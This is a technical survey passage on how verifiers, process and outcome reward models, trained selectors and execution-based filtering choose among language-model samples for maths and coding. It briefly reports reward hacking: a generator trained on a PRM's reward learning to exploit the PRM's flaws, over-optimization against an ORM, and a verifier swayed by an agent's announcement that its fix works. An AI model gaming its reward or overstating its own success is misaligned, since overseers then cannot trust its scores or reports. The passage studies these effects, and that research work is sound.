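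Better training data can increase the gain from a verifier. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds in which the generator wrote 16 solutions per problem. They added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all the solutions to the verifier's, so each round gave the verifier mistakes from a better generator. They trained the verifier on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, to make the correct one more probable. For Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy on maths tests was 6 to 17 points higher than with earlier self-training and verification methods.

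On GSM8K, the V-STaR verifier clearly beat voting with up to 64 samples, but its lead began to narrow beyond that. Weighted voting gave no further improvement. A verifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 paper, trained on the same data, stopped benefiting from more samples after four. Cobbe and colleagues had seen gains up to 400, so the number of samples a verifier can use depends heavily on how it was trained. Hosseini and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights to save computation, which may have hurt the older method's results.

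### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers described so far read a solution and output a score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) gives examples of errors that such a classifier can miss. In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. One solution overlooked "each", charged $8 for the pair, and concluded that he saves $42 instead of $34. The classifier scored it 0.999. In another problem, a solution divided 90 minutes of editing by a total of 7.5 hours to get 12%, without converting the units. The classifier scored it 0.84, probably because 12% looks like a reasonable percentage. The researchers chose these examples to make their point, but these are the errors we would expect from a classifier that relies on surface cues.

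Their alternative trains a language model to write a critique of the solution and then answer "Is the answer correct?" with Yes or No. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K separate critiques:

score = (1/K) × Σ P(Yes | question, solution, critique k).

With K = 32, the Netflix solution scored 0.0015. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques used for training. It could see a reference solution with the right answer while writing the critiques, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. They removed the reference before training the verifier, because the verifier would have none at test time.

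With a 9-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% for a single sample to 93.4%. A verifier trained only on GSM8K also helped on harder tests. The comparison with an ordinary classifier is more modest:

| Test | One sample | Best-of-32, classifier | Best-of-32, written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
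| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from having any trained verifier. Critiques added between one and four points more, and they accounted for nearly all the advantage of the new design, since a version that answered Yes or No without a critique did about as well as the classifier. Critiques also take a lot of compute, because writing 32 for each of 32 solutions makes 1,024 per question. On the MATH competition problems, the verifier with critiques matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with only five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. At 32 critiques per solution, that still required 160 critiques, while the classifier only had to read 32 solutions.

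Zhang and colleagues' trained verifier outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger model that they only prompted to judge the same solutions. Their verifier also improved when they trained it to write correct solutions as well as check solutions, as the 2021 verifier had.

### Models trained to choose

A selector can also read all the candidates together and choose the best one, which lets it compare them where they diverge. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this by reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing a correct solution. The training set drew on 37,000 maths problems that the generator usually failed. Each prompt contained 2 to 16 solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct.

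The tests used eight solutions per problem on AIME, an American high-school competition, and HMMT, a harder student tournament:

| Generator and contest | One sample | Voting | Trained selector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 1.7 billion, AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| 1.7 billion, HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
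| 8 billion, AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 billion, AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| 8 billion, HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 56.7% |

Each contest has only 30 problems, so the lead over voting on AIME amounts to about half a problem. On HMMT the lead is two or three problems, which is more convincing, but the sample is still small. The gain from training is much clearer. Before reinforcement learning, the same small model scored 48.8% as a selector in the first row, hardly better than taking one sample. Afterwards it roughly matched an untrained selector with 8 billion parameters.

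The selector trained only on solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, yet it also worked on solutions from the 8-billion-parameter one. If it had learned only patterns specific to the smaller model's mistakes, it should have done worse on the larger model's solutions. This is stronger evidence against reliance on shallow cues alone than the 2021 size experiment was for it, although some cues, such as length, could carry over between related models.

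Korman's verifier is a language model trained to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer. It scores a candidate by computing the probability of the candidate's written reasoning given its answer. Training also used wrong solutions, pushing the model to give their reasoning a lower probability than that of correct solutions. Korman compared the verifier with voting on 32 samples, counting only problems where some samples were right and some wrong.

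The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target. The verifier chose correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for voting. But Countdown doesn't need a trained verifier, because a few lines of code can check an answer perfectly. On GSM8K, where no such check exists, the verifier chose correctly on 76.5% of 472 problems and voting on 75.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

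Splitting the GSM8K problems by whether most samples were right explains the near-tie:

| GSM8K problems | Number | Verifier | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Correct solutions in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |

The verifier chose the right answer on about 27 problems that voting got wrong, but the wrong answer on about 23 that voting got right. A verifier therefore has to be very reliable on the easy problems for its successes on the hard ones to raise the total noticeably. Weighted voting can limit these losses, since a large majority can outweigh a few misjudged scores.

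A verifier also has an advantage when there are few samples, because it can judge a solution without comparing it to others. When Korman stopped sampling as soon as one solution scored above a threshold, the system reached 74.7% on the GSM8K problems with an average of about two samples. Voting with a similar early-stopping rule reached 69.4% with the same average number of samples and needed about four to match the verifier.

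## Experiments with verifiers trained on each step

An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from labels that mark only whether a whole solution succeeded, not where it went wrong. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. DeepMind researchers compared the two in 2022 and found little difference in final accuracy. OpenAI researchers ran a much larger comparison in 2023 and found that the PRM was clearly better. Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to get step labels without paying people and tested how PRMs perform on harder problems.

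### One solution, two sets of labels

In the kennel problem, the dogs eat 147 kilograms of food a week. Here are two made-up solutions with the labels that each kind of verifier would learn from:

| Step | ORM label | PRM label |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution ending in 154** | | |
| German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 a day | wrong | correct |
| Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 a day | wrong | correct |
| Together they eat 15 + 6 = 22 a day | wrong | wrong |
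| In a week they eat 22 × 7 = 154 | wrong | wrong |
| **Solution ending in 147** | | |
| One Bulldog eats 3 × 7 = 21 a week | correct | correct |
| So the dogs eat 21 × 7 = 147 a week | correct | wrong |

The ORM label for every step is the verdict on the final answer. A PRM label is "correct" only if that step and all earlier steps are correct, so every step after the first mistake is labelled incorrect, even one with valid arithmetic such as 22 × 7 = 154. In the first solution, two sound steps have the ORM label "incorrect". The second solution is a false positive, meaning its final answer is right but its reasoning is not, and its faulty last step has the ORM label "correct".

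After any step, an ORM therefore estimates how likely the generator is to finish with the right answer, while a PRM estimates how likely it is that every step so far is correct.

To rank whole solutions, a system has to turn the PRM's step scores into one number. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, write out the usual rule, which multiplies them:

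score(solution) = Π P(step t is correct | the problem and the steps up to t), over every step t.

The product of the step scores is the chance that the whole solution is right, if each score is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are. Suppose the four steps of the first solution score 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.90. The product is 0.35, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Some researchers use the lowest step score instead, here 0.40. The product slightly penalises long solutions. At 0.98 per step, it is 0.92 for four steps and 0.82 for ten, while the minimum is 0.98 for both.

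### DeepMind's comparison on school arithmetic

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of verifier on GSM8K. Their 70-billion-parameter generator, trained to imitate the human-written solutions, wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. With a verifier, the system chose a final answer by weighted voting and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. Without one, it chose the most common answer and returned a random solution that reached it. For each method, raters also checked 200 solutions with correct answers for mistakes in the reasoning.

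| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

These error rates are now easy to beat. With a single sample, Korman's 0.6-billion-parameter model does better than the voting result. The comparison is still useful, though, and both verifiers clearly beat voting. On final answers, the two verifiers differ by about nine problems out of 1,319. On reasoning, the gap between them is much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The ORM's 4.4% reasoning error rate would be 0.6% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 8.3% if one rater was enough.

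The fall in faulty reasoning shows that the ORM's scores depended on more than whether the final number looked right. The raters checked only solutions with correct final answers, and a verifier that scored the answer alone could not have selected the ones with better reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues were also surprised that, on 913 hand-labelled steps, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched outcome labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing. Part of the gap could also come from the labels. In the first kennel solution, a verifier given only the first two steps has no information about the slip in the third, so it will reasonably score them highly and disagree with their "wrong" outcome label. This can't be the whole explanation,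 because the result was similar when the researchers looked only at the last step. They also warned that the result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

The researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it slightly. The comparison is therefore between outcome labels alone and outcome labels plus a small number of step labels.

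Outcome labels did more harm when they trained the generator directly. A generator trained only on its own solutions with correct final answers made reasoning errors in 19.8% of its correct answers under voting, compared with 11.4% for one trained to imitate human solutions. In one example, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12 but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". With ORM reranking, the outcome-trained generator still made reasoning errors in 12.4% of its correct answers. When the ORM's score replaced the answer check as the training signal, the figure fell to 5.5%.

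A system can also use a verifier's score to decide when not to answer. When the researchers had it decline the 30% of questions whose chosen solutions had the lowest PRM scores, the error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### OpenAI's comparison on competition maths

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues moved to MATH, a set of competition problems, and collected far more labels. Their generator was GPT-4 before any training on human feedback, with a little extra training to put each step on a new line. They kept it fixed throughout and did no reinforcement learning, so any difference in accuracy came from the verifier.

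Hired labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (technically valid but misleading or unhelpful), and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid steering them towards one method. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the other 500.

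The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem:

| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| PRM | 78.2% |

The PRM led at every N, and its lead grew with N. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, a sign of over-optimization, while the PRM's held steady. Weighted voting did not noticeably improve on the PRM alone, and neither did other ways of combining the step scores. When neutral steps were treated as positive, using the product of the scores solved 78.2% of problems and using the minimum solved 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

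The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent American exams in maths, physics and chemistry, which the generator could not have seen in training. With 100 samples, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and voting 61.3%. On calculus and both sciences, the ORM did worse than voting.

The PRM picked out a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that the generator solved once in a thousand tries. The team chose that example to illustrate the method, but also published failures, in which the PRM mostly missed subtle mistakes in counting or algebra. In one, it accepted a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it repeats every 10.

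These scores are no longer impressive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model QwQ-32B-Preview gets 90.6% on a 500-problem MATH test with one answer per problem.

### Separating the labels from the training data

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the main comparison, which is that the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions to each problem, over ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's solutions were specially selected, and only 14% of them ended in the right answer. Outcome labels also include false positives, and it is debatable whether outcome supervision in general is to blame for them.

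More human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used their large PRM as a stand-in for the labellers, much as Gao and colleagues had used a gold reward model in place of people. They trained small verifiers, from models with about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, on identical sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Only the labels differed:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected
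- a single label from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step
- a single label from the answer key

With 500 samples per test problem, training on step labels gave the best results at every training-set size. Training on the large PRM's single label for each solution in turn worked better than training on labels from the answer key, presumably because the PRM caught lucky answers. This suggests that step labels help by removing some false positives and by showing where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues think the location of the error matters most on hard problems, because nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error. Labeling the whole solution wrong therefore adds little, while step labels identify both the error and the good steps before it.

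The experiment may be biased because its labels came from a PRM, whose step judgments may be easier for a small model to imitate than people's. It is still a much fairer test than the main comparison, and their results agree in direction.

The same set-up tested active learning, which means choosing the most useful examples to label. For PRM800K, the researchers had mostly shown labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current best PRM scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer. The PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in such a solution. In the small-scale test, a weak PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of those chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. Retraining the weak PRM along the way, as the team had done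 with the PRM used to collect PRM800K, was unstable in the small-scale test and brought no further gain.

Lightman and colleagues also argued that step labels are better for safety and cost nothing in accuracy, which they call a negative alignment tax.

### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of step data. In their small-scale experiment, a few step labels gave similar accuracy to many outcome labels, and step labels gave higher accuracy than outcome labels as their number grew. This fits the DeepMind set-up well, since Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions but trained their ORM on roughly 680,000 solutions (96 for each of about 7,100 problems).

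The explanation has been only partly tested. The small-scale curves come from competition problems with labels from a model. Neither study collected human step labels for GSM8K on the scale of PRM800K to see whether the PRM also performs better there, which would be the direct test.

Difficulty could matter as well as data. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) suggests that GSM8K solutions are short enough for an ORM to do well without step labels. Labels based on final answers may also be more accurate on GSM8K than on MATH. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), experts with doctoral-level maths checked solutions from 12 open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems contained a mistake, compared with 18.8% for MATH and, for two sets of Olympiad-level problems, 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). Checking the final answer on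 GSM8K therefore gives nearly the same result as reading the whole solution carefully, which leaves step labels less to correct. All three explanations could be true.

### Step labels without people

Human step labels are harder to collect for harder problems. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts the reference solutions, but the first three experts agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 67% for GSM8K. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few experts agreed.

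To label a step, Wang, Li and colleagues have a model finish the solution from that point several times. The step counts as good if any continuation reaches the answer in the key. In the first kennel solution, some continuations from "Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 a day" would reach 147, but probably none from "15 + 6 = 22" would.

On 160 GSM8K steps that the researchers labelled by hand, this method was right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. By the coverage formula, if a model has a 5% chance of recovering from a bad step, at least one continuation succeeds 19% of the time with four tries and 34% with eight, so more bad steps are labelled good. Too few continuations, or too weak a model, cause the opposite error, because a sound step looks bad when the model can't finish the problem. The label therefore depends partly on the model that writes the continuations.

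The researchers used this method to label about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, and tested verifiers with 256 samples per problem:

| Generator | GSM8K: voting | ORM | PRM | MATH: voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

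The PRM beat the ORM every time, usually by a small margin. Wang, Li and colleagues note that the PRM's lead in percentage points is larger on MATH, which supports their idea that step labels matter more on harder problems. However, the PRM removed a larger share of the ORM's errors on GSM8K than on MATH (17% against 7% for LLaMA2-70B), and the same was true for the other two generators. These results are therefore weak evidence that difficulty explains the disagreement between DeepMind and OpenAI.

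On MATH, a PRM trained on these labels also beat one trained on PRM800K. This result doesn't show that the automatic labels are more accurate than human ones, because the automatic dataset was four times larger and PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

The verifier's size also mattered. A 70-billion-parameter PRM improved as the number of samples grew, while a 7-billion-parameter one got worse. Using a small PRM on a large generator's solutions gave lower accuracy than voting.

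Labelling this way takes a lot of computation, because every step needs its own set of continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation with a binary search. It first generates continuations from the middle of a faulty solution. If any of them succeeds, the first error must lie in the second half, and otherwise it probably lies in the first. With 16 steps and eight continuations per check, finding the first error takes 32 continuations instead of 128. OmegaPRM also saves the continuations and searches them for errors. For the same computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as checking every step.

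In the paper's headline result, Gemini Pro, a Google model, improved from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. Most of that gain came from sampling, since a plain majority vote over 64 samples scored 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added the last 2.2 points, or 11 problems. PRMs trained on PRM800K or on labels made by the Math-Shepherd method added 0.4 points or nothing.

Both of these methods need known correct answers. Rahman and colleagues do without them by having a language model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, against 76% for a single check. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the voted labels and tested how well it found the first mistake in a solution. It scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 66.4 for a PRM trained on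 labels from a checker that could see the correct answers. The researchers explain that knowing the answer biased the checker toward approving bad steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting good steps in solutions that didn't.

As with Iyengar's repeated judges, though, the vote keeps any mistake that the checker makes every time.

### Harder problems

The test that Rahman and colleagues used is ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions with the first error marked by experts. A model must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero. Zheng and colleagues tested several PRMs alongside ordinary language models that they simply asked to find the error. The table also includes two PRMs that Alibaba's Qwen team released later, with scores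 from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) for the smaller one and from Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, for the larger:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
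| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

Every model does worse on harder problems, so some of the decline has nothing to do with PRMs. The PRMs trained on automatic labels declined most, and the one trained on human labels declined less. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the labelling method, because labels from sampled continuations suit the model that wrote the solutions and become less reliable when many correct answers rest on faulty steps, as on Omni-MATH. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reports that PRMs trained on continuation labels were much worse at locating errors than one trained on PRM800K, despite having more data.

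The Skywork PRM's collapse may look worse than it is. The model gives each step a score, and the researchers converted scores into verdicts using the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, which may not suit Olympiad problems. A verifier can also be good at choosing between complete solutions but poor at identifying which step failed.

The newer PRMs lose much less on hard problems, but still lose some. Ye and colleagues, citing the Chinese lab DeepSeek, warn that a generator trained with a PRM's reward can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws instead of reasoning better.

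### Proofs

Proofs are a harder case because they have no final answer to compare with a key. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean's formal language, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. The first step that Lean rejects and all later steps count as wrong, and earlier steps count as correct. A second model then reads Lean's error message and tries to filter out failures caused by the formal code rather than the mathematics. The verifier sees only the prose.

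This gave 152,000 step labels on 10,634 proofs with no human labelling, but some of the "wrong" labels are doubtful. Another model checked 30 steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error and found 13 of each 30 sound. Lean had probably rejected these steps for formal reasons, and the filtering had not removed them.

Even so, the labels were useful, though a verifier seems to do best on the kind of text it was trained on. The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, one on these proofs and one on PRM800K. On 200 new proofs from the same source, the Lean-trained verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases and the PRM800K verifier in 60.3%. On ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions, the PRM800K verifier scored 83.0 and the Lean-trained verifier 74.9.

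The researchers also tried best-of-N on human-graded Olympiad proofs. With 16 candidates, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, though only 30% were correct. Even if it had accepted every correct proof, its precision would have been at most 38%, so extra samples could help only a little.

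The Lean-trained verifier's gain over chance is also small, at 3.5 points on 30 problems. General-purpose models judge these proofs far better. On a test where random guessing scores 50%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% with only a prompt, while the Lean-trained verifier scored 66.4% and the PRM800K verifier scored 57.0%.

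## Experiments that check programs by running them

A learned verifier estimates whether an answer is correct, but a computer program can be checked more directly by running it. The system samples many programs, runs each on a few inputs with known correct outputs, and discards those that crash or give a wrong output. This is best-of-N with ordinary code as the selector. Researchers used it to choose among a thousand samples, and soon a million, with little or no help from a trained verifier.

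Programming contests suit the method because their problem descriptions include worked examples. In Backspace, a problem from the contest site Codeforces, someone types a string one character at a time and may press the backspace key in place of any character, which deletes the last character still on the screen. The program must decide whether a second string can result. The description gives four examples: "ba" can come from "ababa", and "ababa" from "aababa", but "bb" can't come from "ababa", and "aaaa" can't come from "aaa".

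Passing those four examples is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that only checks whether the first string ends with the second passes all four, but it wrongly rejects "abc" and "a", even though typing "a" and "b" and then pressing backspace instead of "c" produces "a". Codeforces catches such programs by running many more tests that competitors cannot see.

### Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on Python code from GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short hand-written problems with about eight tests each. The 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. Leading models have since surpassed both scores.

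The second figure measures coverage rather than accuracy, because the tests that picked the winning program also graded it. People using code-completion tools usually have no tests, so the OpenAI team also tried ranking samples by mean log-probability, the average log of the probability the model gave each token in a program. Codex-S, a version with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, 44.5% when the team took the highest-ranked of 100 samples, and 77.5% when the team used the tests to choose. Ranking therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain that choosing with the tests did.

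Ranking programs by the sum of their log-probabilities instead of the mean could do slightly worse than picking at random, presumably because the sum favours short programs, as it favoured short translations. The team also trained a model to write descriptions from code, and picked the program that made the original description most probable, a method similar to the backward model in noisy-channel reranking. This beat random choice but not mean log-probability.

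A more realistic test of selection by execution used APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, each with three examples in its description. Codex wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and only those that passed all three examples were kept. On introductory problems, a single unfiltered sample was correct 4.1% of the time, and a single sample from the filtered set 22.8%. Perfect selection would have reached 25.0%. On the hardest problems, the three figures were 0.02%, 3.0% and 3.2%. Filtering with three examples seems nearly as good as perfect selection here, but the hidden tests in APPS turned out to be weak, so many of the programs counted as correct were probably wrong.

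Unlike scoring text, running generated code can damage the machine it runs on, so the team built an isolated environment, or sandbox, to run it in.

### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode attempted full contest problems, which need longer programs and more algorithmic reasoning than HumanEval problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022) limited the system to ten submissions per problem, however many programs it wrote, because contests penalise wrong submissions.

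The first stage generates up to a million samples per problem. To keep them varied, the system writes half in Python and half in C++, uses a fairly high temperature, and puts randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. With 1,024 samples, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems when every sample got new random tags and 11.9% when all the samples for a problem shared the same random tags.

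The second stage runs every program on the examples in the problem description and discards those that fail, about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of the problems, no program passes. On many others, thousands or tens of thousands pass, and a lot of them are the same solution written differently.

The third stage groups the surviving programs by behaviour. Majority voting cannot work on the text of programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. The DeepMind team instead trained a separate model to write new test inputs, ran the surviving programs on them, and clustered the programs that gave identical outputs. This does not require knowing the correct outputs. On the Backspace problem, the input "abc" and "a" would separate the faulty ending-checker from the correct programs. The system then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it has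 submitted ten. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it repeats the cycle. Starting with the largest cluster worked best, perhaps for the same reason that majority voting works on maths answers.

AlphaCode was tested in simulations of ten past Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, and it made 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Because the contests were simulated, the time penalties are estimates. Under the most and least favourable assumptions, 48.4% or 77.2% of participants would have done better. Leading models have since far surpassed this level.

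The effect of each part appears in a build-up experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, in which the team added one component at a time. Every row uses the example tests as a filter and allows ten submissions:

| Components | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuned model | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| + practice at filling in hidden words of the description | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
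| + tempering, which sharpens the model's probabilities in training | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| + topic tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + labels for correct and incorrect human solutions | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + training that concentrates on solutions the model already finds likely | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

Clustering added 4.2 points at a million samples, nearly as much as the five training changes combined. At 1,000 samples it added nothing, probably because only about six of this model's programs passed the examples on average, so ten submissions could cover them all. The number of samples mattered more than any component. Increasing it from a thousand to a million raised the full system's solve rate from 12.2% to 28.4%, with each tenfold increase adding roughly four to six points. Without the filter, the solve rate stayed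 flat regardless of sample count, since ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten from a thousand. Even with filtering and clustering, the system remained well short of perfect selection.

AlphaCode nearly had a verifier. During training, a small added network learned to predict whether a human submission was correct, but the system did not use these predictions to choose programs. Li, Choi and colleagues knew about this option, since they describe the GSM8K verifiers as a way of reranking samples. The two lines of work also shared researchers, as seven of the twelve on the GSM8K paper had been on the Codex paper three months earlier.

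### Programs and tests that vouch for each other

Outside contests, a problem often comes with no examples. CodeT, a method from Microsoft, has the model write the tests too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem from the same model, where a test is an input with the output the model expects. Many of these tests are wrong, so the method cannot just pick the program that passes the most. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group the score

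score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

One HumanEval problem is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 of the generated tests. Another 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests, presumably because some tests contained the same mistake. The method multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they passed, which gives scores of 13,298 and 6,780, so it returns a correct program. Counting tests alone would have chosen a wrong one.

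The method assumes that wrong programs seldom agree, but they can agree when a description is easy to misread. One programming problem was to sort a list according to the "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first number plus the last. Three programs did that and passed 158 tests, for a score of 3 × 158 = 474. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552, so the method returned a wrong program.

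With the strongest Codex model and 100 samples, these were the results:

| | One sample | Clustering in AlphaCode's style | CodeT | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP (simple Python problems) | 58.1% | 62.0% | 67.7% | 84.5% |

Both selection methods use only the model's own samples and need no training. Much of CodeT's extra gain depends on the quality of the tests. CodeGen, a weaker open model, solved 36.7% of HumanEval with its own tests and 47.7% with tests written by the strongest Codex model. On contest problems, CodeT with 1,000 samples raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 0.7% to 2.1%, when perfect selection would have given 13.9%. A model that doesn't understand a problem is unlikely to write good tests for it. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes using the same agreement to throw out bad tests.

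### Choosing among patches to real software

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives a system a snapshot of a real software project and a description of a bug or requested change. The system writes a patch, which hidden tests grade. The main results here are on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people have checked. A system that makes several attempts can't use the hidden tests to choose among them, so it has to write its own tests, use a learned verifier, or do both.

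Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared all three options on 26 attempts per problem by a 32-billion-parameter agent:

| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

The test method uses a second agent, trained to write ten tests for the reported bug. It first keeps the patches that do best on the project's existing regression tests, which check that old features still work, and then counts how many of the new tests each patch passes. Many patches tie. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests separated the best-ranked correct patch from the best-ranked wrong one. Some tests had bugs that made them fail even on the correct patch. A few were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

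The learned verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the whole record of an attempt, including the agent's comments, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct without running any code. When Jain and colleagues trained one on the patches alone, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They conclude that the verifier relies on cues such as an agent's announcement that its fix works, and they show a wrong patch for which the verifier's internal weights concentrated on passages of that kind. This conclusion may be too harsh, because the record also contains real evidence that a careful human reviewer would want to see, such as the output of commands the agent ran.

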